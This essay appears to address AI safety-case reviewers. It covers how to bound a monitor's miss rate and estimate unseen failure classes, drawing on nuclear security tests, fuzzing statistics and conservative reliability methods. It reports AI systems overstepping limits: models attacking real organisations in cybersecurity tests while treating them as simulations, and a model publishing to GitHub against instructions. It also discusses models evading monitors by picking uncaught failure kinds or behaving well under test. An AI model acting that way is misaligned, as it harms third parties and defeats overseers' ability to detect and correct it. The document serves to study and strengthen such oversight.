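### How nuclear regulators define the attacker

No test could show that a nuclear plant's guards would defeat every possible attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead specifies the attacker that plants must be able to defeat. This specification, called the design basis threat, has been in the regulations since 1979, and the NRC reviews it regularly. The public text, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and who may enter in several groups at different points. They have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicles and help from a knowledgeable insider. The text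 also covers vehicle bombs and cyberattacks.

The NRC tests plants against this threat in force-on-force exercises. Inspectors study the site's defences, run tabletop drills and design scenarios to probe possible weak points, with help from US Special Operations Command. A mock attack force then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons.

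After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC increased the frequency of these inspections from once every eight years to once every three, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). A 2005 law made three years the maximum interval and required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 18 inspections and 33 completed exercises for 2025. The defence was effective in 30 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two. From 2018 to 2025, the NRC recorded between zero and two ineffective exercises a year. Results were much worse in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants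 tested, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and is a longstanding critic of the NRC.

The exercises search for weak points, as red-teaming does, and a real attacker might not resemble the design basis threat, so 30 successes in 33 exercises do not mean that a plant has a 91% chance of repelling a real attack. Lyman points out that the 2001 attackers used hijacked aircraft as missiles, which nobody had foreseen, and that the NRC never required plants to defend against attack from the air. But the list of threats is public, so critics can see that it leaves out aircraft and argue about whether it should.

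The NRC is changing how it runs the exercises. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff advised holding two exercises per inspection, because a single one can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners chose to keep one. They also gave plant owners a larger role in designing scenarios, and decided that after the current three-year cycle owners should conduct the exercise while the NRC only observes. They approved replacing verdicts such as "effective" and "ineffective" with a focus on learning, so future reports to Congress will probably lack the counts above.

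An NRC official told Nuclear News that owners know their plants better than the agency does and would make the scenarios more realistic. Lyman thinks owners who run their own tests have too many chances to favour the guards. Both points apply to AI companies. Staff who know a monitor well are valuable on a red team, but a company that chooses the attackers, the rules and the stopping point should expect others to give the result less weight.

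### What a red-team claim has to name

AI companies have no standard adversary like the design basis threat, so each has to describe its own. A claim based on red-teaming should name the adversary it covers, the effort the red team made and the access the team had. In this invented example, the company also reports a positive control:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Adversary | An agent no better at stealth than our current model, with no knowledge of the monitor's settings or the red team's findings |
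| Effort | Two separate teams, 60 person-days each, stopping after 15 days without a new severe weakness |
| Access | Both teams could read the monitor's prompts and settings, and saw the result of every attempt |
| Positive control | Each team found at least nine of ten weaknesses planted in copies of the monitor |
| Result | After repairs and a retest by a new team, 95% average detection and 70% against the best strategy found |

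If the company can also show that its agents fit the description in the first row, it can reasonably expect a detection rate of at least 70% for the kinds of attack the teams explored. If an agent can read the monitor's settings, the company should rely on a detection rate above zero only if it has evidence that the agent couldn't find a better strategy than the teams did.

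## What can be said about kinds of failure that no one has seen?

A red team can test a monitor only against the attacks it thinks of, and staged tests cover only the failure classes chosen for them. But a safety case has to support a conclusion about everything the AI system might do, including classes of failure missing from every test. A company can't measure a monitor's detection rate on a class it has never seen, but it can sometimes estimate how often new classes will turn up. It can also test how well the monitor detects classes that the monitor's builders did not have in mind.

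### How often will a new kind turn up?

Suppose a company has collected 200 failures by its agents and sorted them into 40 classes. Some classes are common, but 12 contain a single failure and eight contain two. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will belong to none of the 40 classes:

chance of a new class ≈ classes seen once / observations = 12 / 200 = 6%

Of the 200 failures in the collection, 12 are the only ones in their class. If the failures arrived in random order, there was a 12 in 200 chance that the last one was among these 12, and so was of a new kind when it arrived. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is almost the same, which is why the method works.

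Alan Turing developed the method while breaking German naval Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. McAllester and Schapire, in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, show that the estimate is too high on average by at most one divided by the number of observations, which is half a percentage point here.

A single collection can still be unlucky, so McAllester and Schapire also prove an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the mix of classes. With *f₁* for the number of classes seen once and *n* for the number of observations:

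chance of a new class ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

For 200 failures and 95% confidence, the second term is about 65 percentage points, so the upper limit on the share of failures from new classes is 71%, which is nearly useless. Suppose the monitor flags 95% of failures from known classes, and the company cautiously assumes that it flags none from new ones. The monitor then catches about 89% of all failures if 6% are from new classes, but only about 27% if 71% are. The company would need about 34,000 failures to shrink the second term to five percentage points.

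The limit is so loose partly because it has to hold for every possible mix of classes. Later work by McAllester and Ortiz improved the constants, according to *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025), but the margin still shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. A standard approximation for large samples gives an upper limit of about 10% in this example, which is a more sensible working figure but isn't guaranteed to hold. If the company wants an estimate whose error is small relative to the true value, it has to assume something about the source. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator achieves this for every possible source, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains.

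The ecologist's formula known as Chao1 estimates how many classes are still missing. It also uses *f₂*, the number of classes seen twice:

unseen classes ≥ about f₁² / (2f₂) = 144 / 16 = 9

The company should therefore expect at least 49 classes in total. The formula gives only a minimum because the missing 6% could belong to nine classes or to 600 much rarer ones, and the 200 failures would look much the same either way. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If five classes had been seen twice, rather than eight classes, the estimated number of unseen classes would rise from nine to 14.

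Neither figure accounts for severity, and most failures in any real collection are mild. If one failure in a million is an attempt at catastrophic sabotage, that class contributes 0.0001 percentage points to the 6%, so the estimate would hardly change if the class didn't exist.

### Counting species in software

Software testers already use these methods. A fuzzer runs a program on millions of randomly altered inputs to try to make it crash. If a week of fuzzing produces no crash, the tester is in the same position as a company whose red team found nothing. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating the program's behaviours, such as the paths taken through its code, as species and the inputs as animals that an ecologist catches. An input that exposes an undiscovered bug counts as a member of a new species, so the chance of seeing a new species is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new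 bug. The tester can estimate this limit without having found any bugs.

Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a widely used image library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours the chance was below one in a million. The time since the last new path would have misled a tester, because it fell from about 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, as if discoveries were speeding up. Böhme found that this measure can jump by up to four orders of magnitude within a minute. A red team that stops after a set number of days without a new kind of failure relies on a similar measure, so it should also check how many kinds it has seen exactly once.

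Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady. Chao's formula, which is supposed to give a minimum, put the total at about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. The fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the first estimate was probably too high and the second was definitely too low.

Later papers found that the Good–Turing estimate can be badly wrong in either direction. Many fuzzers build on inputs that have already reached new code, which makes a given bug easier to find over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. A tester who trusted them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer. Red teams also build on their successes, so a Good–Turing estimate based on their findings may well be too low.

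The estimate can be far too high when one test reveals many classes at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program whose hundredth test enters a new region and raises the number of code elements seen only once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing 1,021 by 100 tests gives a probability of about 10, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of its former size. An AI company would need the same correction if a single agent run often contained several kinds of failure.

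### What the estimate takes for granted

Good–Turing estimation requires independent observations from a stable source and an agreed way to sort them. AI agents put all of this in doubt.

The failures come in clusters. If 30 of the 200 failures are one mistake that an agent repeated overnight, the company has only 171 separate observations, and the repeated mistake counts as a thirteenth class seen only once. The estimate then rises from 6% (12/200) to 7.6% (13/171).

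A new model or tool changes the source of the failures. If all 200 failures date from before the agents could browse the web, the formula still gives 6%, but that estimate describes only the old model with the old tools. With web access, the agents might post private data on a public site or obey instructions hidden in a web page, and the 200 records can't be used to predict how often. A company that replaces its models every few months may never collect enough failures from one of them to make a good estimate.

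If a misaligned model has information about which kinds of failure the company has caught before, it can choose another kind, and the chance that its next harmful act belongs to a new class could be close to 100%. Good–Turing estimation is therefore of no use against a model that does this, though it may still be useful for failures caused by mistakes or recklessness.

The least obvious problem is how to sort failures into classes. From the same 200 records, reviewers who use broad classes might end up with only two that contain a single failure, for an estimate of 1%, while reviewers who sort so finely that no two failures share a class would get 100%. According to company statements quoted by the Office of Rep. Casar, in one of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself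 that it was still in a simulation. Reviewers could class this as recklessness, bad reasoning or an unauthorised attack, or give it a class of its own. The company should group failures by how its monitor is likely to treat them, and settle the sorting rule before it counts anything.

How the company found the failures also matters. Böhme points out that statistical claims from fuzzing hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, a company that collects failures from its monitor's flags can estimate only how often the monitor will flag something of a new kind. Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents by searching old transcripts, and the Office of Rep. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. A collection built from the monitor's flags would probably have contained none of these incidents, and a Good–Turing estimate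 from it would not have indicated that they were occurring.

A company could try Böhme's approach and sort everything its agents do, not just their failures. If 300 of a million randomly chosen transcripts each showed a behaviour seen in no other transcript in the sample, the chance of a new behaviour in the next transcript would be about 0.03%, and the chance of a new kind of failure would be no higher. But this limit holds only if every new kind of failure also looks like new behaviour. Sabotage that resembles an ordinary coding mistake would go unnoticed into an existing class.

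### Pretending that a known class is unknown

Good–Turing estimation predicts how often new classes will appear, but the company also needs to know how often its monitor would catch them. The most practical test is to withhold a class. The team writes the monitor's prompt, trains any classifier and sets the threshold using only nine of its ten failure classes, then measures the detection rate on the tenth. It repeats this until it has withheld each class once.

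Results of such tests from 2025 and 2026 vary widely. Most of the tests examined classifiers that read users' prompts to a model, not monitors of agents.

The most favourable evidence that monitors can catch unseen kinds of failure comes from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which tested a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. The researchers withheld each of four families of attack from training in turn. The detector caught at least 99.9% of every withheld family, with no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, so the withheld family may not have been very different from the ones used in training.

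*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier on kinds of jailbreak withheld from its training data. The classifier was nearly perfect when closely related kinds remained in that data. Its performance fell most on "ethical appeal", which differed most in meaning from the other kinds.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers on whole datasets withheld from training. The classifiers used a model's internal activity to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, with 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. Fomin measured how often a classifier scored a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, one classifier ranked 99.6% of these pairs correctly. On datasets not used in its training, it ranked 91.2% correctly, making about 22 times as many errors.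 Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a prompt's format could reveal its label. Fomin trained another classifier to identify a prompt's dataset, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Standard techniques for removing such shortcuts did not close the gap.

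Withholding a dataset does not necessarily withhold a failure class, because two datasets can contain the same kind of attack. The result is still a warning for companies whose staff write all the staged failures. If the withheld class has the same authors and format as the others, the monitor may recognise the style. A better test would withhold a class and have a different team write its cases.

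*AutoMonitor-Bench* is the study closest to monitoring an AI's own behaviour. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on about 154,000 examples to recognise misbehaviour such as insecure code, flattery and exploiting loopholes in a task. They tested whether training on kinds that are easy to produce would help the monitor detect subtler kinds it had not seen. The gains were largely confined to similar misbehaviour and did not reliably carry over to new strategies. A larger model might generalise better, but a company should have to show that for its own monitor.

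When a monitor is built on a large general model, the team can keep a class of failure out of its prompt, but the underlying model was probably trained on descriptions of many kinds of sabotage. The monitor may do well on the withheld class for that reason, and do worse on a kind of failure that nobody has described.

The company should report its monitor's worst result on a withheld class as well as the average, because the worst one shows how badly the monitor can do on something unfamiliar.

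The number of classes limits the conclusion more than the number of transcripts does. If the monitor does acceptably on all ten withheld classes, the formula for tests with no misses gives 0.05^(1/10), so the company could be 95% confident that the monitor does acceptably on at least 74% of classes. This would be true even if each class contained thousands of cases. Raising the 74% to 95% would take 59 classes, all with acceptable results. These figures hold only if the tested classes are a random draw from all classes, and they never are, because someone has to think of a class before it can be tested.

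### Unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers face a similar problem with driver assistance and self-driving systems. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera system can work as designed and still fail to recognise an overturned lorry. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers redesign the vehicle to cope with the known hazardous scenarios, and use simulation and road testing to search for unknown ones. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to prove that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

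Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, argued in 2018 that finding and fixing surprises one at a time may never make the remaining risk low enough. Whether this works depends on how the surprises are distributed. The two cases below use illustrative numbers, and in both a car initially meets a surprise every 1,000 miles on average.

| | A few common surprises | A heavy tail of rare ones |
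|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Every 100,000 miles | Every 100 million miles |
| Surprises in the first million miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Drop in surprises after fixing every kind seen | Nearly 100% | About 1% |

In the heavy-tailed case, engineers could fix a thousand problems and leave the car almost as likely to meet a surprise as before. The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes the two cases well, since it is close to zero for the common surprises and about 99% for the heavy tail. An AI company that adds each new failure to its monitor's prompt should therefore track what share of its failures have occurred only once. If that share stays high, adding known failures does little to prepare the monitor for the next one, unless each example also helps it catch other kinds of failure.

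Koopman concluded that a self-driving car needs a way to notice when it meets something unfamiliar, so that it can respond safely. Researchers have started to build tools that do part of this for AI agents. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for distinctive actions, such as those that one model takes and well-behaved models don't, rather than working from a list of bad behaviours. A person then decides whether those actions are a problem. Descriptions of behaviour found this way could make an ordinary AI monitor more accurate.

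Comparing models seems a promising way to find new classes of failure, but it won't reveal a failure that every model shares or a model that imitates normal work.

### Mapping what the tests leave out

Engineers who verify computer chips use coverage maps to find situations that their tests have missed. They list the features that could affect a result, divide each into a few values, and treat every combination as a cell. They then run random tests and report how many fell in each cell and how many failed.

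A map for agents that receive conflicting instructions might have these features:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Source of the conflicting instruction | User, task material, unrelated web page |
| Kind of action | Reversible, irreversible |
| Point in the task | Early, middle, late |
| Agent's access | Own files, shared systems |

That makes 36 cells. If the company has run 500 tests, all involving reversible actions early in a task, at least 30 of the cells are empty. A detection rate from the 500 tests would not show this.

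An OpenAI incident from July 2026 would have fallen into one of these cells. The company had told a model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on contained instructions to publish them on GitHub, and the model did so. OpenAI's public tests for its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included 47 prompts on the general rule for whose instructions take priority, but none on the clause about users who delegate authority to other material. OpenAI also tests agents internally, so the public tests may not cover everything it checks.

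A map can turn some unseen failures into listed but untested ones. The company can then fill the empty cells or state in its safety case that they are empty. But people choose the map's features, so even a full map can miss a failure that depends on something nobody included, such as whether the agent believes it is in a simulation. A full map also offers little protection against a model that deliberately behaves well during tests.

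### Has Anthropic thought of enough?

Anthropic's August 2026 report addresses unseen failures by dividing the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment into three parts: harm that arises naturally through eight listed routes, harm that arises naturally through any other route, and harm from deliberately engineered misalignment. The listed routes include sabotaging safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, escaping the company's control and undermining decisions in major governments. The report's seventh numbered claim is that the risk from unlisted routes is low, because the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

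The argument for this is essentially that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these routes. The objection is that such a list can include only what its authors thought of. If Anthropic had overlooked a ninth route, it could have made the same argument just as confidently. Its list had six routes in April and has eight now, although some of the change may come from dividing up the same threats differently.

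Anthropic's approach has some merit because the routes are broad, so a failure that nobody has imagined in detail may still fall under one of them. Working backwards from catastrophe is also easier than listing everything an agent might do wrong, because few kinds of access are enough to cause a catastrophe. To do enormous damage, an AI would probably have to gain control of important systems, influence powerful people or corrupt its successors. A list of such bottlenecks could be nearly complete, even if nobody can ever list all the ways an agent might misbehave.

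But the claim rests on judgement, and Anthropic's recent experience is a reason for caution. It disclosed incidents in which models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests, often while treating the targets as part of an exercise. None of the eight routes describes this well. The incidents were not catastrophic, so they don't refute the claim, but they show that Anthropic can fail to anticipate a serious kind of failure. Anthropic said it raised its risk rating to "low" because it was more uncertain after these incidents. It was right to raise the estimate, but the correction would have been smaller if the earlier estimate had left enough room for surprises.

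Anthropic could test the claim by freezing its list of routes before each new report and then having outsiders judge whether each serious incident fits one of them. Gathering much evidence would take a long time. If the next four incidents all fitted the list, that would support only the claim that the list covers at least 47% of such incidents. Anthropic could also ask separate groups to draw up lists without seeing its own. The overlap would give a rough minimum for what is missing, as it does when two red teams search for weaknesses.

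### Estimates, assumptions and empty claims

A company can say quite a lot about unseen failures if it makes clear what kind of claim it is making. The figures in these examples are invented.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| "About 6% of failures by this model, with these tools, will be of kinds we have not recorded." | An estimate, if the company found the failures independently of the monitor and sorted them by a fixed rule |
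| "At least nine kinds are missing from our records." | A rough estimate of a minimum |
| "When we withheld each of ten classes, our monitor's detection rate ranged from 20% to 90%." | A measurement, which covers those ten classes |
| "Our monitor will do about as well on classes that nobody has thought of." | An assumption, more plausible when the withheld classes differ widely |
| "Our next model will fail in the same ways as this one." | An assumption, until the company has failures from the next model |
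| "The risk from routes to catastrophe outside our list is low." | An assumption based on expert judgement |
| "Our monitor detects unknown failures." | Empty, unless the company says which failures and how it tested them |
| "We have seen no failures of an unknown kind." | Empty |

The last claim is empty because every company could truthfully make it, since a failure stops being unknown once somebody has seen and described it. A safety case can still include an assumption, but reviewers need to see it labelled as one, along with what would happen if it were false. For example, if the monitor caught nothing from a new class of failure, the company should be able to say which other safeguard would limit the damage.

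## What makes a bound on missed failures conservative?

A company that can't measure its monitor's miss rate exactly can still try to put an upper bound on it. Engineers who assess safety-critical software call such a bound conservative if it stays true under the least favourable assumptions that the evidence allows. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which people tend to call a bound conservative if the number looks high.

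A bound on missed failures is conservative if it is at least as high as the worst miss rate consistent with the evidence, allowing for what the company doesn't know about its own tests. Suppose a monitor misses 2% of staged cases, and the company reports 5% as a precaution without deriving that figure from anything. If real failures are harder to spot than staged ones, the same evidence might be consistent with a miss rate of 30%, in which case 5% is not a conservative bound.

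### Why a small doubt outweighs a small miss rate

In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined a way of padding failure estimates that they had seen in the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. At one stage, the reasoning seemed to be that experts were fairly confident the safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), so they could claim one in 1,000 and treat that figure as certain. For a monitor, each harmful case is a demand and each miss is a failure.

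Suppose an expert is 1 − *x* confident that the miss rate is at most *y*, and isn't willing to say anything more. The doubt, *x*, is the chance that the claim is wrong. Two assumptions give the worst case that fits this belief:

- If the claim is right, the miss rate is as high as the claim permits, which is *y*.
- If the claim is wrong, the monitor misses everything, so its miss rate is 1.

Weighting each by its probability gives the highest possible chance of missing the next harmful case:

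P(miss the next case) ≤ (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 99% confidence in a miss rate of 0.1%, *x* is 0.01 and *y* is 0.001, so the bound is 0.01099, or about 1.1%. That is 11 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. If the company improved the monitor until it could claim 0.01% with the same confidence, the bound would fall only to about 1.01%. If it kept the claim at 0.1% and reduced the doubt to 0.1%, the bound would fall to 0.2%. Bishop and colleagues calculate that to treat 0.1% as certain, an expert needs 99.91% confidence that the true rate is below 0.01%.

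The doubt in this formula is a degree of belief, and it has to cover more than bad luck in testing. If staff think there is a 5% chance that their staged cases give no information about real failures, they can't get the bound below 5%, even with a million of them.

The bound assumes that a monitor misses everything if the claim about it is wrong. That would be excessive for most software, since somebody would have noticed, but it is less far-fetched for AI monitors because the best attack in the 2026 exercise at Anthropic brought the detection rate down to roughly zero. A company with good evidence that its monitor would never miss more than some share *z* of failures can replace the 1 in the formula with *z*. If *z* is 50%, the bound in the example falls from 1.1% to about 0.6%.

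The bound also applies only to the next case. Bishop and colleagues warn that the worst case for one question may not be the worst case for another. The chance of missing ten cases in a row could still be about 1% if there is about a 1% chance that the monitor misses everything. Multiplying 1.1% by itself ten times would wrongly put that chance at practically zero.

### What a record without misses adds

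A single catch is enough to rule out a monitor that misses everything, so the bound falls quickly once there is a record of real performance. Bishop and colleagues calculated the effect for an expert who starts out 99% confident in a failure rate of at most 0.05%. In terms of a monitor, their results are:

| Harmful cases caught, with no misses | Highest chance of missing the next one |
|---|---|
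| 0 | 1.05% |
| 1 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.0504% |

If the claim is wrong, the worst case after one catch is that the monitor misses about half of all cases. After 50 catches, the worst case is that it misses about 2%, since a much worse monitor would probably have missed something by then.

The bound never falls below 0.05%, however long the record gets, because the expert has not said how likely rates below that are. It can go lower if the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults at all. That might be reasonable for a very simple program checked by mathematical proof, but it is hard to imagine anyone claiming this for a language model that reads transcripts.

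An AI company could use these results with a record of only 50 catches and no misses, if the 50 cases are representative of real failures and someone knows about every miss. Staged cases, or a record built only from the monitor's flags, don't meet these conditions by themselves. Anthropic had no miss-free record to use, because its monitor missed two of the seven real transcripts in its April test.

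Companies may also point to time: their agents have run for so many months without a disaster. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how little this supports. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that before the test every rate seems equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If a system has then run for a time *t₀* without failing:

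P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half. A company whose agents have gone a year without serious sabotage therefore has a 50% chance of going another year without it, and a 10% chance of going nine more. To have a 50% chance of going a billion hours without a failure, it would first need a billion hours without one, or about 114,000 years.

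Littlewood and Strigini call the uniform prior "rather unrealistic" because assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They also asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand for a modest test to be enough. In their example, the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers have run it for 1,000 hours without one. One prior that leads to the required 50% starts at 46%, so nearly all the assessor's confidence comes from the prior rather than the test.

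That prior confidence needs its own evidence. A company might cite its track record, but this is also weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If five earlier models all turned out to be safe, the sixth would have a 6/7 chance of being safe, or about 86%. Even this assumes the new model is similar to the old ones, which is doubtful when each is more capable than the last.

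Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically. They attribute this to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics can't fix. Bishop and colleagues cite a paper by Butler and Finelli, also from 1993, to support the same point, that some industries require failure rates so low that nobody may ever be able to show convincingly that software meets them.

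### Conservative Bayesian inference

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which is a judgment of how likely each possible miss rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. Few people have beliefs that detailed, and an assessor who fills the gaps with a convenient curve may get an optimistic answer without noticing.

Conservative Bayesian inference extends the approach of Bishop and colleagues to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes, the assessor then takes every prior that fits those beliefs, updates each one with the test results, and reports the worst answer.

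For example, suppose a company is 90% confident, from experience with an earlier version, that its monitor's miss rate is at most 5%. The monitor then catches 100 out of 100 new, separately written cases. With a uniform prior, the chance of missing the next case of this kind is about 1%. Conservative inference bounds that chance at 14.5% before the test and just over 5% after it. The results after the test differ because the uniform prior includes assumptions about how likely the rates below 5% are, and the company has made no claim about that. If the company can defend more detailed beliefs, the conservative answer moves towards the ordinary Bayesian one.

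*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the method to tests that may not be independent, such as staged cases written from one template. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions work that uses it when a new system appears to improve on an old one. A company that updates its monitor often could use this to carry over some evidence from the previous version, if it had good reason to think the new version was no worse.

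In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply the method to self-driving cars, where evidence is also scarce because fatal crashes are rare per mile driven. They note that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles. Their version lets assessors use what they knew before the road tests, for example about the car's design, without biasing the assessment towards optimism.

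*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that a conservative method can require far more evidence than a conventional one. Its example uses a target from a study by RAND, a US research organisation, of 95% confidence that a car's fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers. A conventional statistical test needs about five billion miles, assuming 43 people die along the way. With the prior beliefs chosen for the example, conservative inference needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods. All of these distances are impractical, so the choice of method hardly matters for that target, but in other cases a gap this large may tempt a company to choose its method after seeing the results.

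### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Counting only failures discards information, because a test without a failure may have come close to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use these near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful output, instead of recording only whether it did so in one attempt. They then use the most dangerous queries in a small test to predict how dangerous the worst queries in a much larger set will be.

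Let *Q(n)* be the probability of harm that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. Among the most dangerous queries, the researchers found that this approximately follows:

−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

They estimate the constants *c* and *k* from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. In the invented example below, −ln *Q* halves each time *n* grows tenfold. The company tested 1,000 queries, so the last two rows are forecasts.

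| Danger level reached by | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 query in 10 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

In this case, the 1,000 tests would probably have looked reassuring, but after a release to many users, some of their queries would produce harmful output more than a third of the time.

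To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been very far off.

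They also forecast how often models would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the worst system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) was off by about five percentage points on average. When no prompt in the test had made the model favour the misaligned answer, the average error rose to 14 points. A company most needs a forecast in those cases, because its ordinary tests found nothing.

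The forecasts are impressive for such small samples, but they aren't conservative bounds. In the chemical and biological tests they were too low 34% of the time, while a 95% bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. The method gives no margin of error. It also assumes that real queries come from the same source as the test queries, which would be false if users adapted their queries to the model. In their tests, the researchers extrapolated by a factor of at most about 1,000, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries a day.

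The method forecasts how often a model misbehaves, not how often a monitor misses the misbehavior. A company could try something similar with its monitor by running it many times on each staged case, finding the cases it comes closest to missing, and extrapolating from those. The result would still apply only to cases written the same way.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates rare behaviour by sampling from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often, then correcting for the difference. If the altered version gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer is given a weight of one thousandth. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given query. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful output.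 The main danger is that the estimate can be much too low if the altered version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does produce.

OpenAI has tried simulating deployment to estimate how common various behaviours will be. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough. Forecasts like these can show that a problem is likely, and a company should act when they do, but they are much weaker evidence that a problem is unlikely.

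### Should a whole safety case have a number?

A bound on the miss rate supports only one claim in a safety case. Some researchers also want to calculate how confident a reader should be in the case's overall conclusion.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in every component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be very hard to achieve, and harder still for a complete safety case. They still recommend assessing confidence, because producing the numbers shows which doubts matter most and improves the argument.

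They based their calculation on Assurance 2.0, a method for building and assessing safety cases. Its developers have since changed their advice. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend simply multiplying confidences or adding doubts in general, because the result is always very low and hardly depends on what the argument is. They now choose a formula according to how the supporting claims relate to each other. For three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, the choice makes an enormous difference:

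| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and their doubts may not overlap at all | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate third of the risk | 85% |
| Each addresses the whole risk, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

A company could inflate its confidence figure by describing its claims as independent lines of support. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require a separate argument that the chosen structure is right, and multiply the combined confidence in the claims by the confidence in that argument. In their example, two methods of checking software together give 99.5% confidence if they are independent and adequate. Confidence that they meet those conditions is only 90%, so the total drops to about 89.5%.

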